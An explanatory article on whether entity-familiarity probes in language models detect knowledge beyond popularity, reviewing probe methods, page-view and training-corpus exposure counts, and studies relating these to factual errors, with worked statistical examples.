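# Do entity-familiarity probes in language models measure more than popularity?

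## What familiarity probes read, and why popularity might explain them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text, and it learns many facts in the process. It also produces hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, often when a question concerns an entity (such as a person, place or film) that its training text barely covered. Since 2024, several research groups have found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, differ between entities it can answer questions about and entities it cannot. This difference appears before the model starts its answer. A familiarity probe is a small classifier or regression that turns those activations into a score for how reliably the model answers questions about an entity correctly.

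Such a score could tell a developer when to look a fact up instead of relying on the model. But the entities a model answers questions about most accurately are mostly the ones people write about most. A probe that only estimated popularity would therefore also predict errors, and a table of Wikipedia page views might do the same job with almost no computation. Whether probes measure anything beyond popularity depends on what they read, so we start with how a model processes a name.

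### How a name ends up in one vector

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". The model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer the vector at a given position changes by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

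The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention in these models can only use earlier positions, so only the last token of a name has access to all the others. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) explains that in "Space Needle", the model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space", because the text might still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". Most familiarity probes take their reading at the last token of the name, called the final entity token.

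There is good evidence that facts about an entity collect at the final token of its name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took about 1,200 factual queries that GPT-2 answered correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J. At each layer they found the 50 vocabulary items that the vector at the final entity token most resembled, then measured the share that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. In the later layers the share was close to 50%. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The average of the name's raw token vectors, before any layer had acted on them, gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Switching off parts of the network showed that the early MLP layers were the main source of the added information.

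Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied which layers of the language model Pythia 2.8B do the work in one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. The task requires combining the parts of a name, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport. In the first two layers, attention combines the name's tokens at the position of the last token. The MLPs in the next five layers then convert the result into a representation of the athlete. After those layers, a simple linear readout gave the right sport about 90% of the time. Attention in later layers hardly mattered for the lookup, since replacing its output with an average reduced accuracy only slightly.

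*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found the same division of labour in twelve models, with attention passing on the earlier fragments and the MLP composing them, though it studied ordinary words that also exist as single tokens, which most full names do not. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models of the Qwen family, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall at the final entity token. Models can also fail to assemble a word at all. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), 23% of multi-token words never became readable as whole words at their last token. A low familiarity score might therefore sometimes mean that the model failed to assemble the name, not that it lacks facts about it. The recall experiments offer little help in separating these two explanations, because both Geva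 and colleagues and the DeepMind team kept only cases that the model got right.

### From a vector to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built theirs as follows. They took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure, and wrote about five questions for each. The share that a model answered correctly became that entity's label. They then gave the model the bare phrase "This document describes", followed by the name, and collected the activations at the final entity token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the stack. After rescaling and averaging, this gave one vector z per entity. The probe is

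score = σ(θ · z)

where θ holds the weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ until the scores lie as close as possible to the labels, in squared error. The test uses entities that played no part in the training.

Other probes need only a yes-or-no label. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that lucky guesses will put some entities in the wrong class. (Their own directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate directions.)

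With two classes, an even simpler method is the difference of means. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) defines it as θ = μ¹ − μ⁰, the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, with known entities averaging (4, 2) and unknown ones (1, 2). The difference is (3, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new entity at (3, 5) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 9. The midpoint of the two averages scores 7.5, so the new entity falls on the known side. A direction fitted this way to known and unknown entities is a familiarity direction.

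Logistic regression, the usual alternative, finds the weights that best separate the training examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can perform better when the groups differ in ways their averages miss. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case where the examples also vary along a second feature unrelated to the label. Logistic regression can then produce a skewed direction, while the difference of means still finds the intended one. But popularity is closely related to the label, so neither method removes it. If the known entities average 10,000 page views a month and the unknown ones 100, subtracting the means keeps everything in the activations that varies with that gap. Logistic regression will also use popularity wherever it helps separate the classes.

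### Page views, mentions and co-occurrences

Popularity is the attention an entity gets in the world, usually measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, adopted this measure for practical reasons. Page views are easy to look up, whereas counting an entity's appearances in a training corpus requires linking names to entities across billions of tokens, which gives noisy results. The developers of models such as GPT-3 also have not released the corpus.

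Page views are a proxy for pretraining exposure, which Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, define as how often an entity appears in the training text under any of its names. They could count these appearances because the OLMo models' training corpus is public. They had to handle aliases carefully because "us", a legitimate short form of "United States of America", also matches the ordinary pronoun. Counts can also be too low. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that exact-match counts for sentences are a lower bound on true exposure, since the search misses any copy with a changed comma or line break. Counts of names similarly miss variant spellings, as well as references by pronouns such as "he" and "she".

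A co-occurrence count is even narrower, recording how often the subject and the answer of one particular fact appear together. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A document that mentions both may not state the fact. When they read a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

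These three measures can give different results for the same entity. Page views measure how often people read about an entity, while exposure measures how often it appears in text, so a village that appears in thousands of machine-made lists can have high exposure and almost no readers. Page views also keep changing after training ends, which is why Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting them at the corpus's cut-off date. And a name may appear very often in the training data without the relevant fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that, for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with counts of the subject alone or the answer alone.

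### Three statistics

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose two known entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The known entity scores higher in three of the four known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it measures only how consistently the two rise or fall together. For example, if a model correctly answers 20%, 40% and 60% of questions about three entities with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 page views, the Spearman correlation between page views and accuracy is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.87, because accuracy rises in equal steps and page views do not. With the logarithm of page views, Pearson is also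 1. Using raw page views in a Pearson correlation can therefore make popularity look like a weaker predictor than it is.

### Three causal pictures

Exposure produces knowledge and is not merely correlated with it. Kandpal and colleagues removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy was sharply lower than that of a model trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents. It is still unclear where the probe score fits in this causal chain. The arrows below mean "causes", and the double arrow means "tends to go with".

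```
Shared cause:   knowledge <-- exposure --> probe score
Readout:        exposure --> knowledge --> probe score
Surface form:   knowledge <-- exposure <--> look of the name --> probe score
```

A model might answer questions correctly about one footballer but fail on another with the same number of page views, perhaps because the first appears in long profiles and the second mostly in match reports.

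If exposure is a shared cause, frequent names change the activations whether or not the model learned any facts, and the probe detects that change. Frequency does seem to have such an effect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work in which entities frequent in training tended to have longer activation vectors. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues could estimate how often a term had occurred in training from measurements of the model's representations. A probe could therefore detect exposure, though neither result shows that familiarity probes rely on it. If a probe measures only exposure, the two footballers should get the same score apart from noise, and the AUROC over many such pairs should be 0.5. But equal page views do not guarantee equal exposure, and if the known footballer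 also had more mentions in the training text, such a probe would score him higher too.

On the readout account, the probe responds to what the model has learned, so the known footballer should score higher even when mentions are equal. Exposure is then one cause of the knowledge we want to measure, and comparing only entities with equal exposure removes some of the variation in that knowledge. A toy calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Let knowledge be the sum of two independent parts with variance 1 each, one due to exposure and one due to everything else, and let the probe score be knowledge plus independent noise, also of variance 1. The Pearson correlation between score and knowledge is 2/√6, or 0.82, across all entities, and 1/√2, or 0.71, among entities with equal exposure. The correlation falls because knowledge varies less among those entities, even though the probe reads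 it equally well. A probe that reads knowledge may therefore improve only modestly on popularity, so requiring it to add to popularity is a stricter test than requiring it to measure knowledge.

The surface-form account is that probes respond to clues in the name itself, such as its spelling, length in tokens and apparent nationality, rather than to the model's knowledge. Some of these clues go with fame. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that activates on "Michael Joordan" and another that activates on "Michael Jordan". A readout of knowledge would behave like that, but so would a detector of odd spellings. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the probability that a model assigns to a name with no question attached had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with page views across 22 models. This result is hard to attribute to one account, since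 a name can be probable because it is made of common parts or because that person appeared often in the training data. Surface clues can also contaminate the labels. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models can sometimes guess a nationality from the name alone, and a correct guess counts as knowledge.

A probe that read only the form of a name would score the footballers differently if their names looked different, but the gap would point the wrong way as often as the right way. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model at several sizes, puts rough bounds on the effect of a name's appearance. A measure of how widely the activations spread separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 or higher, while the number of tokens in the name reached only 0.69 with one tokenizer and 0.52 with another. But the activation measure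 also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, although the model should know almost nothing about either group. The paper treats that range as an upper limit on what the name's appearance contributes, since the model may have been faintly familiar with the real names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) uses invented names with the same token length as real ones, which removes length as a clue but not spelling.

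The result for famous and obscure athletes is strong evidence against a purely surface-form account. It does not distinguish shared cause from readout, because famous athletes are mentioned more often in the training text and the model has also learned more facts about them. Pairs like the two footballers can help separate these two explanations if they are matched on mentions in the training text as well as page views.

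## How well popularity and training counts predict factual errors

In most tests since 2022, language models have answered questions about popular entities more accurately than questions about obscure ones. If page views predicted almost perfectly which answers would be wrong, a familiarity probe could add little. Two early works established the effect, one using page views and the other using counts from the training text.

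### Page views and accuracy

*When Not to Trust Language Models* drew its PopQA questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The triples covered 16 relations, such as occupation, director and capital. Fixed templates turned them into about 14,000 questions, each paired with the monthly page views of its subject. Ten models answered the questions from memory, ranging from a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to two versions of GPT-3. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

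GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right, and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, got 25%. The logarithm of page views had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with whether davinci-003, the newer GPT-3 version, answered correctly, and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. Larger models generally showed stronger correlations, probably because small models also get many questions about popular entities wrong.

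PopQA's sampling method probably raises these figures. Most Wikidata entities are obscure, so the sampling favoured entities whose names were frequent in a sample of web text. The questions therefore cover a wide range of popularity, which tends to produce a larger correlation than a narrow range would.

The link between popularity and accuracy varied greatly with the relation a question asked about. On questions about directors and authors, accuracy was fairly low and, in larger models, often rose clearly with popularity. On questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because a village's name can suggest its country. On questions about colour, models often gave the most common answer, such as red. In EntityQuestions, a second dataset that the study used, many questions about the capitals of obscure places contained their own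 answers. For example, the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce" is Marseille. Popularity predicts errors poorly on such questions because the model can guess the answer. A familiarity probe would have the same problem, since it could correctly score a village as unfamiliar but wrongly predict that the model would misidentify its country.

Popularity still predicted errors well enough to help decide when the model needed extra text. The study set a page-view threshold for each relation and added text, either retrieved or written by the model itself, only when the subject fell below it. With this rule, davinci-003 reached 46.5% accuracy on questions not used to set the thresholds, 5.3 percentage points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Part of the gain came from not adding text for popular entities, because retrieved text sometimes introduced errors. In one comparison,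 adding a retrieved paragraph turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10% of the questions.

### Training documents and accuracy

Page views cannot show whether the training text is responsible for the effect. Kandpal and colleagues addressed this with their co-occurrence counts. To get the counts, they used software to match names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and Natural Questions, a set of real web searches. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models and BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with up to 176 billion parameters, because both families' training data is public.

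The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. These figures are averages over bands of questions grouped by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Kandpal and colleagues left out bands with fewer than 500 questions.

The models' errors on rare facts seem to come from gaps in what they memorized, rather than from harder questions. Human annotators who could see the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. When GPT-Neo models received the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, their accuracy followed roughly the same pattern.

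Kandpal and colleagues tested causation directly by retraining. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on all of C4, a large collection of web text, and a second on C4 without the documents relevant to 100 TriviaQA questions from each band. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, so removing those documents changed little.

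The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would lower its accuracy somewhat on all questions. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing these with questions whose documents they had kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. They describe the general loss as slight, though, so it probably does not explain a large drop. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the experiment only compares keeping all the relevant documents with removing them all. It shows that models learn popular facts from those documents, but not how much accuracy changes when a fact appears in 200 documents instead of 100.

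### The same fact in two directions

Even an exact co-occurrence count would not fully predict factual errors, because models do not treat the two entities in a fact alike. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the OLMo 2 models. The researchers counted how often each entity's names occur in Dolma, an 11-terabyte public training corpus released with the OLMo series. They chose four relations that hold in both directions: being married, being siblings, being twin towns and sharing a border. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model accepted that Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul but had trouble with the equivalent statement that Raul has a brother named Diego.

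Each fact appeared in up to 36 versions, using different names for the two entities, and counted as recognised if the model accepted any version. The clearest results came from married couples in which one name occurred at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other at most 1,000 times. In one set of 1,005 couples, the 32-billion-parameter model recognised 71% of the marriages when the question put the frequent name first and 45% when it put the rare name first. For siblings, the figures were 79% and 68%. For shared borders, the gap was not significant. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference for any relation.

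The same number of documents mention both spouses whichever name comes first, so co-occurrence cannot explain the gap. He et al. suggest that frequent entities more often appear as the subjects of sentences, so the model has mostly seen the frequent name placed before the rarer one. However, the test included only true statements, and a famous name in first position might make a model more willing to say yes whether or not it knows the fact. False statements about the same people would have tested for that. Some models do seem to agree too readily. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 89% of one set of twin-town facts, while the much larger OLMo model accepted 18%.

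Recognition also did not always improve with higher counts. When the frequent name came first, the larger OLMo model recognised 71% of marriages if the other spouse's name occurred up to 1,000 times, 77% at 1,000 to 10,000, and 75% at 10,000 to 100,000. It recognised only 67% when both names occurred more than 100,000 times. One possible reason is that the counts match strings of letters, so the count for a person with a common name includes mentions of everyone who shares it.

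### How much scale helps

The two early works disagreed about the effect of making models larger. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and davinci-003 answered 19%. Accuracy rose with size mainly on questions about entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concluded that scaling lowers the popularity a fact needs for a model to learn it reliably, but that this threshold would not fall far into the long tail.

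Kandpal and colleagues did find that scale helped with rare facts. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of their size. But the line was so shallow that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions.)

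Later work supports the logarithmic pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many obscure facts they know. But size is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between the logarithm of size and a combined score for factual knowledge across ten models, yet Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

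The forecasts for the long tail now look too pessimistic. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on facts that are very rare on the web, such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right in a single run. The questions differ from those in the earlier studies, and there is no matching set about famous entities, so the result can't show whether the accuracy gap between famous and rare entities has closed.

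*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that the gap remains, but that it now partly reflects failures to recall stored facts rather than a lack of stored facts. It analyzed 4 million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many errors were recall failures, which disproportionately affected long-tail facts. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these failures. Popularity can therefore still predict errors in a model that has stored nearly all the facts, and a probe could correctly detect stored knowledge but fail to predict the error.

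### Popularity and false claims in recent models

A model can be less accurate than another without hallucinating more, because it can decline to answer. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of the long-tail questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 69%. But they gave wrong answers at similar rates, 19% and 17%, because Claude declined to answer 15% of the questions and Gemini declined none. A study that counts unanswered questions as errors would make Claude look much more prone to hallucination than it was.

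Language models have more opportunities to make things up in long answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had language models write about a total of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided each class, from most to least viewed, into a head, a middle and a tail that each received a third of the class's page views. The head for rivers contained only 81 of about 41,000 rivers. An automatic checker split each text into claims and looked for evidence for each one. The share of GPT-5's claims that were supported was 0.74–0.88 for head entities and 0.50–0.63 for tail entities.

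Checks of this kind can exaggerate the effect of popularity. Rare entities have short Wikipedia pages, so a true claim about one is more likely to lack support there. Braslavski and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding very short pages and collecting other pages that link to the rare entities. Shared names are another problem for rare entities. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a model may describe the wrong one accurately.

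Giordano and Razniewski found that the effect of popularity differed between models. They asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as triples, and to return an empty list if they did not know it. Precision was the share of a model's triples that the reference texts supported, and recall was the share of facts in those texts that the model's triples covered. Another language model judged both support and coverage. To test the effect of popularity, they grouped entities by the number of statements on their Wikidata pages and sampled 200 from each group.

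| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | Llama 4 Scout recall | Llama 4 Scout precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.340 | 0.690 | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.092 | 0.464 |
| 20–49 | 0.340 | 0.642 | 0.368 | 0.428 | 0.092 | 0.430 |
| 50 or more | 0.472 | 0.622 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.086 | 0.434 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its claims about them were supported. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures for popular entities, and Llama 4 Scout barely changed on either. If this pattern is right, popularity predicts a larger share of unsupported claims in GPT-5.4 and a smaller share in DeepSeek V3.2.

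The fall in GPT-5.4's precision is fairly uncertain, though. Each figure comes from 500 sampled triples. If the triples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 0.068 would run from about 0.01 to 0.13, but triples about the same entity are probably correlated, which would widen the interval. Unsupported claims may also be true. In the main experiment, the reference texts contradicted under 5% of GPT-5.4's triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 28%. Those texts included at most 20 web documents per entity, so they probably missed more true facts about famous entities than about obscure ones. The prompt may also have contributed to the fall, because it said to expect 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Requests for longer lists may lead a model to include claims in which it has lower confidence.

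DeepSeek V3.2 had the same prompt and the same kind of reference texts, so these problems cannot fully explain why the two models differ. How often they return an empty list may matter more. Given 100 entities that do not exist, GPT-5.4 produced claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, so GPT-5.4 probably also returned more empty lists for obscure real entities. An empty list contains no claims and cannot lower precision, so GPT-5.4's precision in the least popular group would mostly reflect the obscure entities it had some information about, while DeepSeek's would include more guesses.

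The popularity groups are only a rough guide to exposure. He et al. found a correlation of just 0.29 between the logarithms of an entity's count in Wikidata and its count in Dolma. Giordano and Razniewski included only entities with at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of 2,000 characters or more, so even their least popular group leaves out the most obscure entities.

### From groups of questions to single questions

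Kandpal and colleagues' band averages rise steeply, while the PopQA correlation for single questions is only about 0.4 at best. These results are compatible. Suppose a model answers 500 questions, 100 at each of five levels of popularity:

| Monthly page views | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 35 |

Accuracy is 35% overall, the same as GPT-3's on PopQA. The five group averages lie on a straight line against the logarithm of page views, so their correlation with it is exactly 1. Across the 500 individual questions, the correlation is 0.44. The variance of the right-or-wrong outcomes is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and the variance of the five group averages is 0.045, so popularity accounts for 0.045/0.2275, or about 20%, of the variation. The correlation is the square root of that share. The other 80%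 is variation between questions at the same level of popularity, which disappears when we average each group.

The best rule for predicting individual errors from page views is to expect a right answer only at a million views and a wrong one otherwise. (At 100,000 views, either guess does equally well.) This rule is correct for 355 of the 500 questions, or 71%, compared with 65% for always expecting a wrong answer. The AUROC of page views is 0.76, which is clearly better than guessing but leaves many errors unpredicted.

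The correlation also depends on which questions we include. It falls to 0.15 among the 200 questions in the two most popular groups, although the underlying relationship is the same. Popularity may therefore look like a much weaker predictor in an application where nearly all the questions concern well-known entities than it does on PopQA, which covers a wide range of popularity.

Averaging several questions about each entity has the opposite effect. Gottesman and Geva's labels, for example, average about five questions per entity. If the questions about an entity are independent once we know its page views, averaging five of them cuts the average within-group variance from the table's 0.1825 to 0.0365. The correlation between log page views and the entity's score is then √(0.045/0.0815), or 0.74. The same model, with the same effect of popularity, can therefore have a correlation of 0.74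 for entity scores and 0.44 for single answers.

A low correlation for single questions does not show that a probe could do better. In the example, page views give the exact chance of an error at every level, yet the correlation is only 0.44. Whether a probe could improve on this depends on why the model answers some questions at 10,000 views correctly and others incorrectly. If the training text covers some people in more depth than others, as with the two footballers, a probe that detects the difference could predict many more of the errors. But if the model gets each person's profession right and their birthplace wrong, errors depend on which fact the question asks for, and a single score for the whole entity would not help.

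Chance in the model's answers can't explain the remaining variation either. Kandpal and colleagues had their models choose the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Something in the model determines which questions at 10,000 views it answers correctly, even if no simple probe can detect it.

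## How closely page views match what a model was trained on

Entities with equal page views can differ in how much exposure a model had to them in training, so a probe could predict errors better than page views do just by detecting exposure. The less closely page views follow exposure, the larger this advantage could be. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with exposure for OLMo 3, whose training corpus contains 7.4 trillion tokens.

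### Counting names in 7.4 trillion tokens

Scanning 27 terabytes of text for every name would take far too long, so Mozafari and colleagues indexed the corpus with Infini-gram, which counts how often any sequence of tokens occurs. Infini-gram sorts all positions in the corpus by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all occurrences of "Joe Montana" are next to one another in the list. It finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, and the distance between the two gives the count. In a single list of 7.4 trillion positions, each search would take about 43 steps, though the actual index is split into 128 parts. Building the index took a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each.

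Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. Wikidata also lists the entities' aliases, and they used GPT-4.1 to keep only those that refer exclusively to the entity. The exposure count combines mentions of the entity's main name and the remaining aliases. Overlapping matches count once, so "Barack Obama" does not count a second time as "Obama".

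Finally, they ranked the entities of each type by exposure and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent, which gave 2,000 entities in total. They dropped the 4,600 in between because they also wanted the models to compare entities in pairs, and using all 5,000 entities per type would have taken about 750 million prompts instead of 4.8 million. For each remaining entity, they added up Wikipedia page views from July 2015, when the public data begin, to the end of 2024.

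### Why the overall correlation is so high

The Spearman correlation between page views and exposure averaged 0.755 across the five types, ranging from 0.688 for products to 0.826 for locations. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure and real-world popularity agree well. But the average correlation was 0.408 among the frequent entities alone and 0.101 among the rare ones.

Dropping the middle raises the overall figure a great deal. Suppose page views ranked every frequent entity above every rare one but ordered the entities within each group at random. The ranks from 1 to 400 have a mean of 200.5 and a variance of about 13,333. The two groups have mean ranks of 100.5 and 300.5, each 100 away from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups accounts for 100² = 10,000 of that variance. The Spearman correlation would be 10,000/13,333, or 0.75, even though page views contained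 no information beyond which group an entity belonged to. More generally, when the groups do not overlap,

overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × (average correlation within the two groups)

For people, the correlation was 0.003 within the rarely mentioned group and 0.557 within the frequently mentioned group, so the formula gives 0.82, matching the study's figure. Page views therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but had essentially no relation to the order within the rarely mentioned group. For organizations, works of art and products, the formula gives between 0.79 and 0.83, but the actual correlations were between 0.69 and 0.73, so page views must have placed some of these entities in the wrong group.

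The correlations within each group understate the relationship, because a narrow range of exposure lowers a correlation. If page views and exposure were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 across all 5,000 entities, keeping only the 200 at each end would give a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.73 overall and just under 0.2 within each group. The OLMo results look fairly similar. The correlation for a random sample of entities may therefore be closer to 0.5 than to 0.755, but this is a rough guess, since real popularity data may not be normally distributed.

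The narrow range probably affects the rare group most. A few entities have very large counts and most have very small ones, so the 200 most frequent people can differ from one another by factors of hundreds, while the 200 rarest are all close to the bottom. Missing articles may add to the problem, because many Wikidata entries have no Wikipedia page and the study does not explain how it treated them. If it counted them as having zero views, they would all tie in a ranking by page views.

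### The models' own popularity judgments

Mozafari and colleagues also asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular the entities were. In one version, a model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it saw two entities with their aliases and chose the more popular one, with a majority vote over three attempts. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, then turned these choices into one score per entity. It sets the scores so that the chance that A is chosen over B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores.

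| Spearman correlation with exposure | All entities | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| Pairwise judgments, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| Pairwise judgments, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| Direct scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| Direct scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |

In the rare group, both kinds of judgment followed exposure more closely than page views did. A narrow range cannot explain this difference, since all the signals ranked the same entities. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the pairwise judgments were ahead by 0.18 and 0.21, while an average over five types, with 200 entities per type in each group, has a margin of error of about 0.06. The results for frequent entities are more mixed. The smaller model's pairwise judgments led by only 0.04, and both models' direct scores did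 worse than page views.

Some of the advantage could come from an error that the judgments share with the counts. The GPT-4.1 filter applied only to aliases, so the count includes matches for an entity's main name even when that name is ambiguous. An obscure film whose title is an everyday word would have thousands of unrelated matches. A model's rating of the film might also be too high because the word is familiar, while the film's Wikipedia page would get few views. This could partly explain why page views correlated with exposure at just 0.160 among frequent works of art, compared with 0.701 among frequent locations. It explains less in the rare group, because an entity with an ambiguous name would usually have too many matches to be in that group.

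The models' judgments most likely contain information about exposure that page views lack, especially in the long tail, where models make most of their errors. If that information is also in the activations at the final entity token, a familiarity probe could outperform page views in the long tail while detecting only exposure, and controlling for page views would not fully remove the effect of exposure. The judgments do not show that this happens in any particular probe. A model might also judge popularity from the facts it remembers about an entity, in which case its judgments would partly reflect knowledge.

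### Counting mentions instead of strings

Infini-gram finds strings of tokens, and a string often doesn't make clear which entity a text is about. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) took its counts directly from Infini-gram and found an average of about 190,000 occurrences per entity for facts about official languages. Such a count would include "French" in a recipe as well as in a sentence about the language.

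In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tried to count actual mentions of entities. They used English Wikipedia as a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens and labelled its mentions of 7.3 million entities by combining three methods. Hyperlinks gave the most reliable labels, but Wikipedia editors usually link only the first mention in an article. An entity-linking model labelled further names by comparing their context with descriptions of candidate entities. A coreference model then connected phrases such as "the team" to the names they stand for. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, the combined system labelled one "Buffalo" as the Buffalo Bills football team and another as the city. A manual check of 112 mentions found three errors.

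The researchers compared this system with string searches on 1,000 entities. For each entity and method, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether up to 100 sampled passages really mentioned the entity. The labels produced more correct passages than the string searches for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the search. As the methods returned more passages, the share that were correct stayed at 97% or more with the labels. It fell to 84% with a case-sensitive search for the main name, which is roughly how Infini-gram works, and to 27% with a case-insensitive search that included all of Wikidata's aliases.

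Unfiltered aliases therefore did more harm than good. The aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light", which is better known as a name for Paris. Searching for only the main name missed many passages and found none for some entities of moderate frequency. Mozafari and colleagues' filter is a reasonable compromise, but its accuracy depends on GPT-4.1 identifying an alias's other meanings, which is hardest for obscure entities.

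String counts miss pronouns and descriptions, but models may learn least from these mentions, since Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities.

### Which count predicts accuracy best

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with between 170 million and 1 billion parameters on the labelled corpus. On PopQA, the models reached 7.4% accuracy overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the corpus. Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on far more text, reached 8.7% overall and 67% on those questions.

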